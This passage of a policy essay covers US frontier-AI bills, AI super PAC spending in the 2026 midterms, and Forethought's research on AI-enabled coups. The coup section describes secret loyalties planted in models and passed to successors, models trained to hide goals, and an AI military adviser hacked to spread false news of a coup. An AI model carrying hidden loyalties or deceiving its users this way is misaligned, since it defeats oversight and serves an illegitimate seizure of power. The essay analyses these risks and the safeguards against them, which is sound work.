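Hashim does think the draft handles company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research better than FRONTIER does. He attributes the rest to Anthropic wanting to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, and thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the preemption wording was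 "not precise enough" and would change.

The draft doesn't fit well with the charge that Anthropic wants rules in order to keep out its rivals, because cheap audits and weak officials would help those rivals about as much as Anthropic. It fits better with the idea that Anthropic has learned to fear the government. But the industry, including Anthropic, can also benefit from a weak federal law that stops the states from passing strong ones.

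### Stopping a model and punishing a lab

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model on Monday, and the commerce secretary has good evidence that the model could help amateurs make a biological weapon.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government testers already on site would probably have found the problem first. The secretary could block the release, and the lab could challenge the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the secretary's lawyers would have to build a detailed case and win in court before Monday. Judges can act quickly in an emergency, but the judge here would have to settle technical questions about biology and AI without relying on the department's judgement. In Anthropic's own suit against the Pentagon, the first injunction took 17 days and the final ruling more than five months. If the lab published the model's weights before the court issued an order, the order would come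 too late, because people would already have copies.

If the evidence were weak and the president were furious with the lab, as Trump was with Anthropic in February, the secretary could still issue the same order under SAFE, call the danger urgent and keep the details secret. The lab might win in the end, but it would lose sales and staff while it waited. Jacobs says the emergency power covers only "a serious and immediate danger" and her outline promises due process, but judges often accept the government's word on security. The D.C. Circuit largely did so when it upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Anthropic's draft would protect the lab much better, because a secretary with a weak case would probably lose before doing any damage.

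That protection has a large gap, since Trump was able to punish Anthropic without a law about frontier models. Officials used procurement law to call it a supply chain risk and, by Lieu's account, export law against its models. An administration that couldn't win under Anthropic's draft could use those laws instead unless Congress limited them too.

The choice between the two bills depends mainly on whether wrongly blocking a model seems worse than wrongly allowing its release. A lab can release a blocked model later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, which favours SAFE. However, if one lab criticises the president and has its model blocked, other labs may keep quiet, and that damage also lasts.

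Congress could avoid some of the problem by making blocking orders expire. The secretary might be allowed to block a model for two weeks, after which the order would lapse unless a judge, who would not have to defer to the department, extended it. This would let regulators stop an imminent release while limiting the delay a vindictive official could impose alone to two weeks. The law would also have to bar officials from reissuing an order on the same evidence.

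### Sanders's ban and the public stake

Sanders and Greg Casar, a progressive House Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. For people worried about concentrated power, the best argument for the bill is that it would deny superintelligence to everyone they fear, including both Musk and Anthropic's founders.

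Officials would still have to enforce the ban. Reason, the libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, most labs would be breaking the law from the first day, and officials would choose which of them to pursue. A broad ban could then give an administration as much power over individual companies as a licence does. Casar now prioritises a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. SAFE, which already has a Republican sponsor, would let the Commerce Department do something similar.

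Sanders's other plan would give the public 50% ownership of the largest AI companies. Making the public an owner responds to the worry that income will move from workers to the owners of capital. Gage's AI Populists are the plan's natural supporters. Some Republicans might also be open to it, since The American Conservative found supporters of government stakes in AI companies among both the right's Skeptics and its techno-optimists. Conservatives who put small government first would object to the state owning half of a private industry.

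Owning half of Anthropic's stock would not necessarily give the government control of the company. Because of the founders' controlling share, the government could still lose every general vote unless the law changed the company's voting rules.

If the public's shares carried real votes, somebody in government would have to cast them. A president who controlled that person would have less need to block a model or blacklist a lab, because he could press the lab's board to replace its chief executive. The government would also profit from companies it was supposed to police, and might protect them from new competitors. Non-voting shares would avoid most of the danger of presidential influence, but would leave the owners whom Sanders calls oligarchs in charge. The plan can spread the money without shifting much control, but shifting control as well would mean trusting the officials who received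 it.

### Who could pass a bill?

Support for binding rules crosses party lines more easily than support for any one regulator. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many allies, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. FRONTIER does not meet the first demand. SAFE comes closer to what the groups want, though its main testers would work for the government.

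Some Republicans who help set the agenda in Congress want at least emergency controls on AI. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A bill from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Progressives may like that even less than a regulator in the Commerce Department, because Homeland Security also runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In the Senate, the populist Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

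Both parties have reason to dislike a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Democrats would be giving emergency powers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom a Senate committee has just authorised a subpoena for over chip exports. Republicans would be building an office that a Democratic president could take over in 2029 and fill with the kind of officials Andreessen says he met under Biden. A separate bipartisan commission might not be safer, since Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. State laws, private lawsuits and outside evaluators are harder for one president to control, so they may protect a lab's critics and competitors better than moving the regulator to another department would.

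In October, many Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress began. Hashim and Irwin mention one possibility, a reported bill from John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the two sides seemed far from agreement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. He has little reason to sign a law that restricts his own officials. He might sign one that gives them more power, but many Democrats would least want to pass that kind of bill.

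## Money and results in the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, in the first general election in which groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to a tracker from the news site Transformer that Gage cites. Supporters of stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and their opponents spent $27.9 million.

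These totals are not final, because committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Even $79 million is small by the standards of party politics. The pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. paid out $471 million during the year, about six times as much, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 3 December.

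### Three networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to oppose strict AI rules and promote a single national law that would override state laws. The group fears regulators, particularly those in the states. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it backs candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI".

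Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces this approach to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily against candidates who wanted tougher rules. The threat of such spending matters more than any single race, because if lawmakers believe they will lose their seats for opposing an industry, most of them will leave it alone and the industry won't need to spend much.

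The Public First network wants binding rules for frontier labs. It has a super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the $40 million on elections. The gift could still help campaigns indirectly, because the nonprofit can spend it on other work and save its other donations for elections. People who suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture will probably distrust this network too.

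The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, oppose the AI industry and the politicians it supports. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors. It says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that it targeted both Democrats and Republicans. The similarly named Guardrails Action made a threat much like Fairshake's in a letter described in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The group promised "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety rules.

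### What the advertisements were about

Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that the two largest networks' advertisements in the early primaries in Texas, North Carolina, New York and Illinois were mostly about immigration, Trump and health care, not AI. This makes sense if the aim is to elect friendly lawmakers, since voters don't need to know why a group supports a candidate. But it also means that a win for a candidate who campaigned on immigration doesn't show what voters think of AI.

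AI came up more often in the autumn. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in the Kansas Senate race, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement appealed to the conservative fear of regulators and used the two names as party cues. It also supports Gage's view of the group as an ally of the Tech Right. The Republican, Roger Marshall, lost, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 on him.

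Democratic candidates attacked the industry itself. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won the Senate race by 51.1% to 46.7%, although Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million to help Graham. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

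### Leading the Future's wins and losses

The two big networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost in June, possibly because of Leading the Future's spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, held similar views on AI regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

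After that, it mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. Surprisingly, that included $200,000 spent on Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who wants the government to be able to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

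CNBC reported after the New York primary that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two still to face voters. Such a record can make a group look much more powerful than it is if it includes many safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

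In November, Leading the Future lost in South Carolina and in close House races in Montana and North Carolina. The network also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won by about 5 points in a race that Sataua lists among the most competitive. Gage's claim that the network lost every competitive general election race it entered is therefore slightly unfair.

The network had already lost some supporters. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation, apparently separate from the $25 million he and his wife had already given, after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. A spokesman for Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving the network money. Hashim and Irwin think the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some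 of them with partisan moves.

These losses may help explain why Leading the Future spent much less than the total it had announced. In April, it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. The April figure may have included pledges that donors never paid, and some of the money went to state politics, including a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

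### Public First's two-party strategy

Public First supports candidates in both parties because it thinks both have to take responsibility for the issue. A law that only one party wants may not survive that party's next defeat, and Democrats can't override a Trump veto without Republican votes.

The table shows five candidates for whom the amounts are known.

| Candidate | Race | Public First's spending | Result |
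|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Colorado's 8th District | About $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | California's 11th District | At least $3 million to a super PAC supporting him | Won |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican | Nebraska Senate | About $274,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer, Republican | Florida's 25th District | About $857,000 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques, Republican | Alabama's 2nd District | About $960,000, in the primary | Lost |

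Gage lists two more Democrats who won, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, and two more Republicans who lost, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas. In total, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost.

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and groups that had nothing to do with AI had very similar results, so the AI groups' record is not good evidence that AI safety helps Democrats and hurts Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general election money that backed winners. The shares were 3% for SLF PAC and 4% for CLF, the main Republican groups in Senate and House races, and 100% for WinSenate and 91% for HMP, their Democratic counterparts. One of Public First's five Republicans won, which was about as good a result as anyone could have expected that year.

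Even the wins are weak evidence, because other factors could explain them. Ricketts had $13.5 million of help from Fairshake, far more than Public First contributed. Wiener has worked on AI safety for years, but he was running in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win.

A fairer test would compare Republicans backed by Public First with similar Republicans it did not support. Researchers could measure how far each candidate ran ahead of or behind the party's usual vote in the district. If Public First's candidates did better, AI safety might be helping them despite the bad year. But that could happen only if voters knew the candidates' views on AI, which the early advertisements rarely mentioned.

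The strategy worked better in primaries than in the general election. All the Public First-backed candidates in CNBC's count except Bores won their nominations. Marques was one of several Republicans who then lost in November, even though his district's new boundaries favoured his party.

Public First supports candidates from both parties, so it sometimes opposes Democrats. In Florida, its Republican arm spent money to help Singer unseat Moskowitz, while Leading the Future spent money to keep Moskowitz in Congress. Progressives who share Public First's fear of unregulated labs might reasonably ask why it was helping Republicans gain a seat. Public First would reply that it needs Republican votes, and that may prove true in the new Congress. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still has no Republican sponsor, and most of the Republicans Public First tried to elect will not be in Congress to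 sponsor it.

### A record of 11 for 11

Gage reports that every candidate the two populist groups targeted in the general election lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, but both targeted Husted, so there were ten in all.

Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans, so a group that picked vulnerable Republicans could have had the same record without changing any votes. To illustrate, if each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing whatever the populists did, and the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 95% each, it would be about 63%. The races were not independent, because a national swing moves many of them in the same direction, and that makes nine losses even more likely.

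The amounts were also fairly small. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and by mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to help Husted in Ohio, and he lost. His defeat is much better evidence of the limits of industry money than of the influence of a few million dollars from populists.

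The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A swing towards the Democrats can't easily explain his defeat, which makes it the most interesting result on either list. But it is only one race, and Gomez may have had other problems.

In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time". He won three weeks later, although Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million to help his opponent. So a candidate could take one of the strictest positions on AI and still win a competitive state, at least in a good year for his party.

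### The votes on data centres

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. In Ohio, Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville and Piqua banned them outright. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts zoning disputes and non-binding advisory questions alongside bans.

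People could vote against a data centre without voting for the other party, so these votes are better evidence of a coalition between left and right than the races for Congress are, but a poor explanation for Democratic victories. Piqua, for example, is in a strongly Republican county.

Local opponents often decide where such votes take place, and residents who are happy with their data centre have little reason to call one, so voters in the 41 places were probably more hostile to data centres than average. But data centres were disliked elsewhere too. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new ones.

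Media outlets with different audiences emphasised different reasons why voters rejected data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), in Fox Business, mentions electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), in Capital B, which covers Black communities, also mentions utility bills but adds pollution and years of work by Black environmental organisers. Of these reasons, local control is the closest to a fear of concentrated power, since it is about whether a town can refuse a large company. As with the moratorium on state AI laws, the two sides could oppose the same thing for different reasons.

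### How each side read the result

Before the election, Trump blamed opposition to AI on a "SICK conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it. In *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought this was bad politics as well as bad policy. Democratic leaders were cautious. For *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, who all wanted the party to confront the industry more aggressively. They blamed the party's hesitation on big money, timid leadership and short-term thinking in campaigns. In a poll Winsor cites, 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage Big Tech, social media and AI.

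Democrats in Congress became bolder after the vote. Within about a month, Trahan had dropped preemption from the FRONTIER Act and Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats may have concluded that the industry's money was less dangerous than they had feared, but they had also just won a majority, which would make most politicians bolder.

Some on the left saw a broader defeat for the industry. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an article in *In These Times*, argues that technology companies and their executives spent hundreds of millions of dollars on both parties and largely lost. That is a fair description of Fairshake and Leading the Future, but not of AI money as a whole, most of which came from groups that wanted more regulation.

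All three networks plan to continue. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might", while Leading the Future said that 2028 "will show who actually cares". Hashim and Irwin predicted in October that Leading the Future would return with a much more partisan plan. If that means backing mainly Republicans, the group may meet resistance within that party too, because Josh Hawley, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, has been sharpening his attacks on AI and Big Tech.

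## Research on AI-enabled power grabs and the attempt to stay neutral between parties

Public First tried to keep AI safety from becoming one party's cause by backing candidates from both. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups have mostly left parties out by using actor-neutral framing, which means describing a risk and the safeguards against it without naming a party, person or country as the likely culprit. In Forethought's report on the subject, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about presidents, generals and company chiefs but don't name the culprits in their scenarios.

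### How a few people could seize a country

A military coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect each other to do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most will join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters therefore take over a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. They can succeed with a small part of the army even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them.

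An executive coup is usually slower than a military one. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop him, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but have recently looked less secure against executive ones.

Advanced AI could make both kinds easier, partly because leaders could make an AI workforce openly loyal to themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival replaces soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first, so some will obey illegal orders. This could happen without the president planning a coup, because leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient AI and people check new systems less carefully in an emergency. Davidson told AXRP that even 10% of the robots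 might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

AI could also have a secret loyalty. A company's chief executive might tell the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden allegiance into the next model. That model would pass it on to its successor, and so on until such models controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide simple goals, though these are easy to detect. Davidson sees two serious obstacles for the executive: somebody might discover the hidden loyalty years later with a new test, and an army will probably use hundreds of different AI systems, which would be hard to subvert together. A president wouldn't need secrecy, since he could publicly demand loyal AI and claim a legal right to it.

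Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. Forethought imagines a group of officers with sole access to the most advanced hacking tools. They break into the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and make it tell everyone, at the same moment, that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from Singh's radio station, except that each officer hears it from an adviser he trusts.

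These dangers can reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive with better AI than the auditors have could hide a system's loyalty from them.

### The proposed safeguards

Forethought wants rules about how people may use AI, technical barriers that enforce the rules, and more people with the power to object. The table lists five of its proposals, whom each would restrain, and one way each could fail.

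| Safeguard | What it involves | Whom it restrains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Government systems refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them | Presidents and generals | The law is unclear, or a leader changes it |
| Divided command | Nobody directs enough military AI to stage a coup; big decisions need several approvals | Presidents and generals | A government drops the rule in wartime to act faster |
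| Audits for secret loyalties | Outsiders examine a model, its training data and ideally the code behind it | Company leaders | Auditors get too little access, or have weaker AI than the company |
| Several suppliers | The military buys AI from more than one developer | Company leaders | The suppliers all design their systems with the same company's AI |
| Shared access | Auditors and legislators from all major parties can use or monitor the strongest systems | Company leaders and officials | Someone leaks or misuses a dangerous system |

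A powerful leader could try to remove these safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many people would seize power only if given an easy chance, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could defeat them. They add that a government can't change a company's terms of service on its own. That was true in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the government still punished the company for keeping its terms, so contracts now look like a weaker barrier than they did in April 2025.

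### Roles and invented companies

Forethought identifies likely culprits by the job they hold and makes no claim about how many of them would try to seize power. It also doesn't assume that the culprit is a villain. Someone might try to do so out of ambition, to advance an ideology, or because they believed that leaving power with others would lead to catastrophe.

80,000 Hours uses invented companies in its scenario. A firm called Apex AI gains three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development. An unnamed president proposes blocking Apex's merger with its rival Paradox AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that China will overtake America and the economy will collapse, so the president drops the proposal. 80,000 Hours says it has no real-world actors in mind.

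Hadshar wrote that article and part of the Forethought report, so their similar style is not evidence that researchers in general have settled on it.

An 80,000 Hours article recommends less adversarial language, for reasons that have little to do with American parties. It warns that work on this subject can easily backfire. The work could provoke people who hope to gain from concentrated power, give them ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone tries to seize power before someone else does. The article suggests that "power concentration" is a safer phrase than "power grabs". By that standard, Forethought took a risk by putting "coups" in its title.

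The researchers are less guarded in speech than in their report. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that Trump had clashed with the military when he wanted its help against protests, and that many commentators thought democratic checks were already eroding badly in the United States. He also criticised Elon Musk for changing Grok's instructions to promote political views he liked, "in a totally shameless way". These remarks suggest that Davidson was worried about Trump and Musk that summer.

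Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions the reported use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president and in choosing targets in Iran. But it calls for a nonpartisan coalition of AI safety advocates, constitutional lawyers, civil liberties groups and defence thinkers, on the grounds that people in all parties should want the government to use AI responsibly.

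### Why leave the parties out?

The best reason to focus on the office rather than the person is that offices change hands. A safeguard designed around Trump has to work as well under whoever succeeds him, and a law aimed at Musk would do nothing about Anthropic's founders. Focusing on the office also makes lawmakers consider what its next occupant could do with any power they create, which people tend to forget when their own side is about to win.

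A second reason is that lasting rules usually need votes from both parties. A Republican senator could support a limit on "any president" much more easily than a bill described as protection from Trump.

Davidson and his co-authors also use the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. They argue that because nobody can be sure who will be in a position to seize power with AI, even powerful people have a selfish reason to make such a seizure impossible. They note that leaders have accepted similar limits before. George Washington and most later presidents chose not to seek a third term, and the Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block bills, although a simple majority could abolish it.

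The argument is weaker for people who already know they are ahead. A lab with a two-year lead would give up much more by accepting strict limits than a lab in fourth place. Agreement should therefore be easiest while the race is close, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

The last reason to stay neutral is that many conservatives may stop reading a report they see as an attack on Trump, and many progressives may stop reading one they see as an excuse to leave tech billionaires alone. Neutral wording can't completely solve this problem, because readers also judge who is speaking. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research for the report while working at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic would probably make David Sacks distrust the report, even though it names nobody.

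### One rule under two presidents

Suppose Congress required every AI system in the federal government to refuse illegal orders, even when they came from the president.

A Republican president tells the immigration service's AI to continue deporting a group of people after the Supreme Court orders the government to stop. The system refuses. The president could still ask human officials to do it, but they could refuse too, resign or tell a journalist.

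A few years later, a Democratic president tells the Education Department's AI to keep cancelling student loans after the Supreme Court has ruled the plan illegal, and the system again refuses. In both cases, many of the president's own voters would want the order carried out. The rule will therefore last only if people in each party value its limits on their opponents more than they resent its limits on their own side.

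Neither of these orders is a coup, but the rule would work the same way if a president who had lost an election told AI-controlled security forces to keep Congress from meeting. It would replace a protection that currently comes from people refusing orders. Forethought notes that several South Korean commanders did so during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse.

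The rule is much harder to apply when the law is unclear. Imagine that the president declares an emergency and no court has yet decided whether it is valid. Forethought considers several ways for an AI system to choose, and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow what the authors of its instructions intended, but they might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- It could obey a court or committee, but then the committee could stage a coup.
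- It could interpret the text for itself, but it might act on a loophole that everyone had missed.

Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that the system could predict how the Supreme Court's justices would rule if they ruled in good faith. This would avoid giving the justices unlimited power, but it would not seem neutral to everyone. Republican presidents appointed most of the current justices, and a Democrat might see the rule as giving conservatives a veto over all of the federal government's computers. Republicans might object just as much to a system that predicted the rulings of lower courts.

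Forethought's firmest advice is to test such a system on an enormous number of difficult cases before the government uses it. Testers could check for party bias by writing each case twice, once with a Republican president and once with a Democrat, and seeing whether the system gives the same answer. Anthropic already uses similar paired requests to look for political bias in Claude. Lawyers from both parties could choose the cases, and the government could publish most of the results.

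Even a perfect version of the rule would not stop a president whose party controlled Congress and changed the law first. Davidson cites Hungary as a recent case of a leader gradually removing the checks on his own power. Divided command would help, as would a more speculative idea in the Forethought report to forbid fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens. That ban leaves much less room for legal argument and would bind both presidents equally.

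AI that obeys the law too strictly also poses a danger. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain and asked whether AI loyal to the law would make such changes impossible. Davidson agreed that it might. He said that once AI runs the army, its designers will already have decided, perhaps unintentionally, which side it takes in a constitutional crisis.

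### What neutrality can hide

Critics of neutral framing can object that the risks are not equal. Only one person is president at a time, and only a few companies are near the frontier. If one of them is much more dangerous than the rest, a report about "heads of state" and "AI projects" leaves out the most useful fact. Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, which he called "very made up". He wondered whether it should be higher, because either a president or a company could carry one out. He did not divide the figure between particular people, although the risk presumably depends heavily on who holds the relevant jobs.

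Researchers could remain neutral by asking the same questions about every administration and every lab, including whether it obeys court orders, whether it punishes people who refuse illegal instructions, who can use its best models, and who checks what they do with them. One administration might do far worse than another, and researchers could publish that result without giving up neutral standards. Forethought did not attempt this, and its neutrality would be more valuable if someone did.

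Neutrality can also look evasive while a real government is acting. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it follow his directives, despite resignations and an outcry in the press. The report came out in April 2025, when DOGE was sending its staff into federal agencies. Many readers must have thought of Trump, and some may have felt it was cowardly not to name him.

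GAO's audits of DOGE offer one model for this research, because they report what the auditors found without calling anyone an oligarch. A researcher can likewise name an official and an act, then judge both by a rule that would also apply to the other party. The official's supporters would still be upset, but they would have a specific claim to dispute.

A more pessimistic objection is that AI will divide the parties whatever researchers write. Some of the industry's richest figures have allied themselves with Trump, so opposition to them will gather on the left. On this view, researchers who wait for a nonpartisan movement will miss the chance to influence the partisan one that forms instead.

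Researchers have less influence over this than presidents and donors. But the pessimists have to explain why senators of both parties rejected the moratorium, and why strongly Republican places banned data centres. The issue could still polarise, and researchers could prepare for that by working with the critics of AI in each party separately, which would not require a single movement that everyone was comfortable in.

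The most worrying objection is that warning about coups might encourage one. A president who believed that a lab was about to seize power might take control of the lab "to protect democracy". The lab's leaders, expecting this, might hide their best model from the government. Each side could believe it was acting in defence. Naming a culprit makes this worse by telling one group whom to fear, but a neutral warning could have the same effect, because readers will decide for themselves whom to suspect.

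For most people who fear that a rival group will use AI to seize power, trying to seize it first is a poor response. If five groups tried and had equal chances, each would have at most a one in five chance of success, and a member of the winning group could still lose a later struggle inside it. Safeguards that the groups can check, such as audits and shared access, can protect each group without it having to win. But they only work if people believe the checks are real, and a group that was already well ahead might prefer to try to win.

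### When a neutral safeguard favours one side

A safeguard can be neutral in its wording and still shift power from one group to another. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, a podcast host, Hadshar gave the example of audits for secret loyalties. A well-intentioned company might secretly build in a way to shut down its AI if a government used it to seize power. Auditors who found and removed this feature would make a company coup harder, but would also remove a check on the government.

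A hidden off-switch of this kind would have confirmed the Pentagon's fears about Claude. Many progressives might welcome such a switch under Trump but worry if Musk's company installed one under a Democratic president.

Davidson's suggestion of using two suppliers may be better, because neither would have to keep a secret. One company's AI could control a military robot, and another company's AI could shut it down. The government would know about the arrangement, and neither company could take over the robot alone. Officials would need to choose companies unlikely to conspire with each other or with the president.

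Trump's order against "woke AI" raises a similar problem. Forethought's 2026 post praises the order's two principles and proposes refining them and putting them into law. This is consistent with actor-neutral thinking, since a rule's merit doesn't depend on who signed it. But many progressives would see a law based on the order as a conservative victory. Congress could make the rule more credible by giving examples of bias from both sides and taking the power to define neutrality away from the White House.

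Partisan rivalry may even help neutral rules pass. The same post, written before the midterms, said a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would probably take more interest in oversight. It recommends using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway, for measures such as keeping complete logs of the government's AI use and letting whistleblowers speak to Congress. Only a Pentagon directive now governs autonomous weapons, and officials could withdraw it at any time. Democrats might write limits on such weapons into law because they distrust Trump, but the limits would also apply to the next Democratic president.

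### What persuasion experiments suggest

In *Party over Policy* (2003), a study of party cues, Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. When no party was named, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told students which party supported the plan, they mostly followed their own party, even if that meant conservatives backing generous benefits. The students generally denied that the party label had influenced them.

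In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how Trump's name affects people's policy views. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal side and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they were told he held. This suggests that a report on coups that names Trump as the culprit could turn some Republicans against safeguards they would otherwise like.

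Party cues don't stop people from responding to arguments, though. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, and told some people that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved opinions more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive with the cue as without it. So the claim that a partisan report loses half its audience is probably too strong. A report that accused a reader's own leader of planning a coup might still provoke a stronger reaction than a message the leader merely disagreed with.

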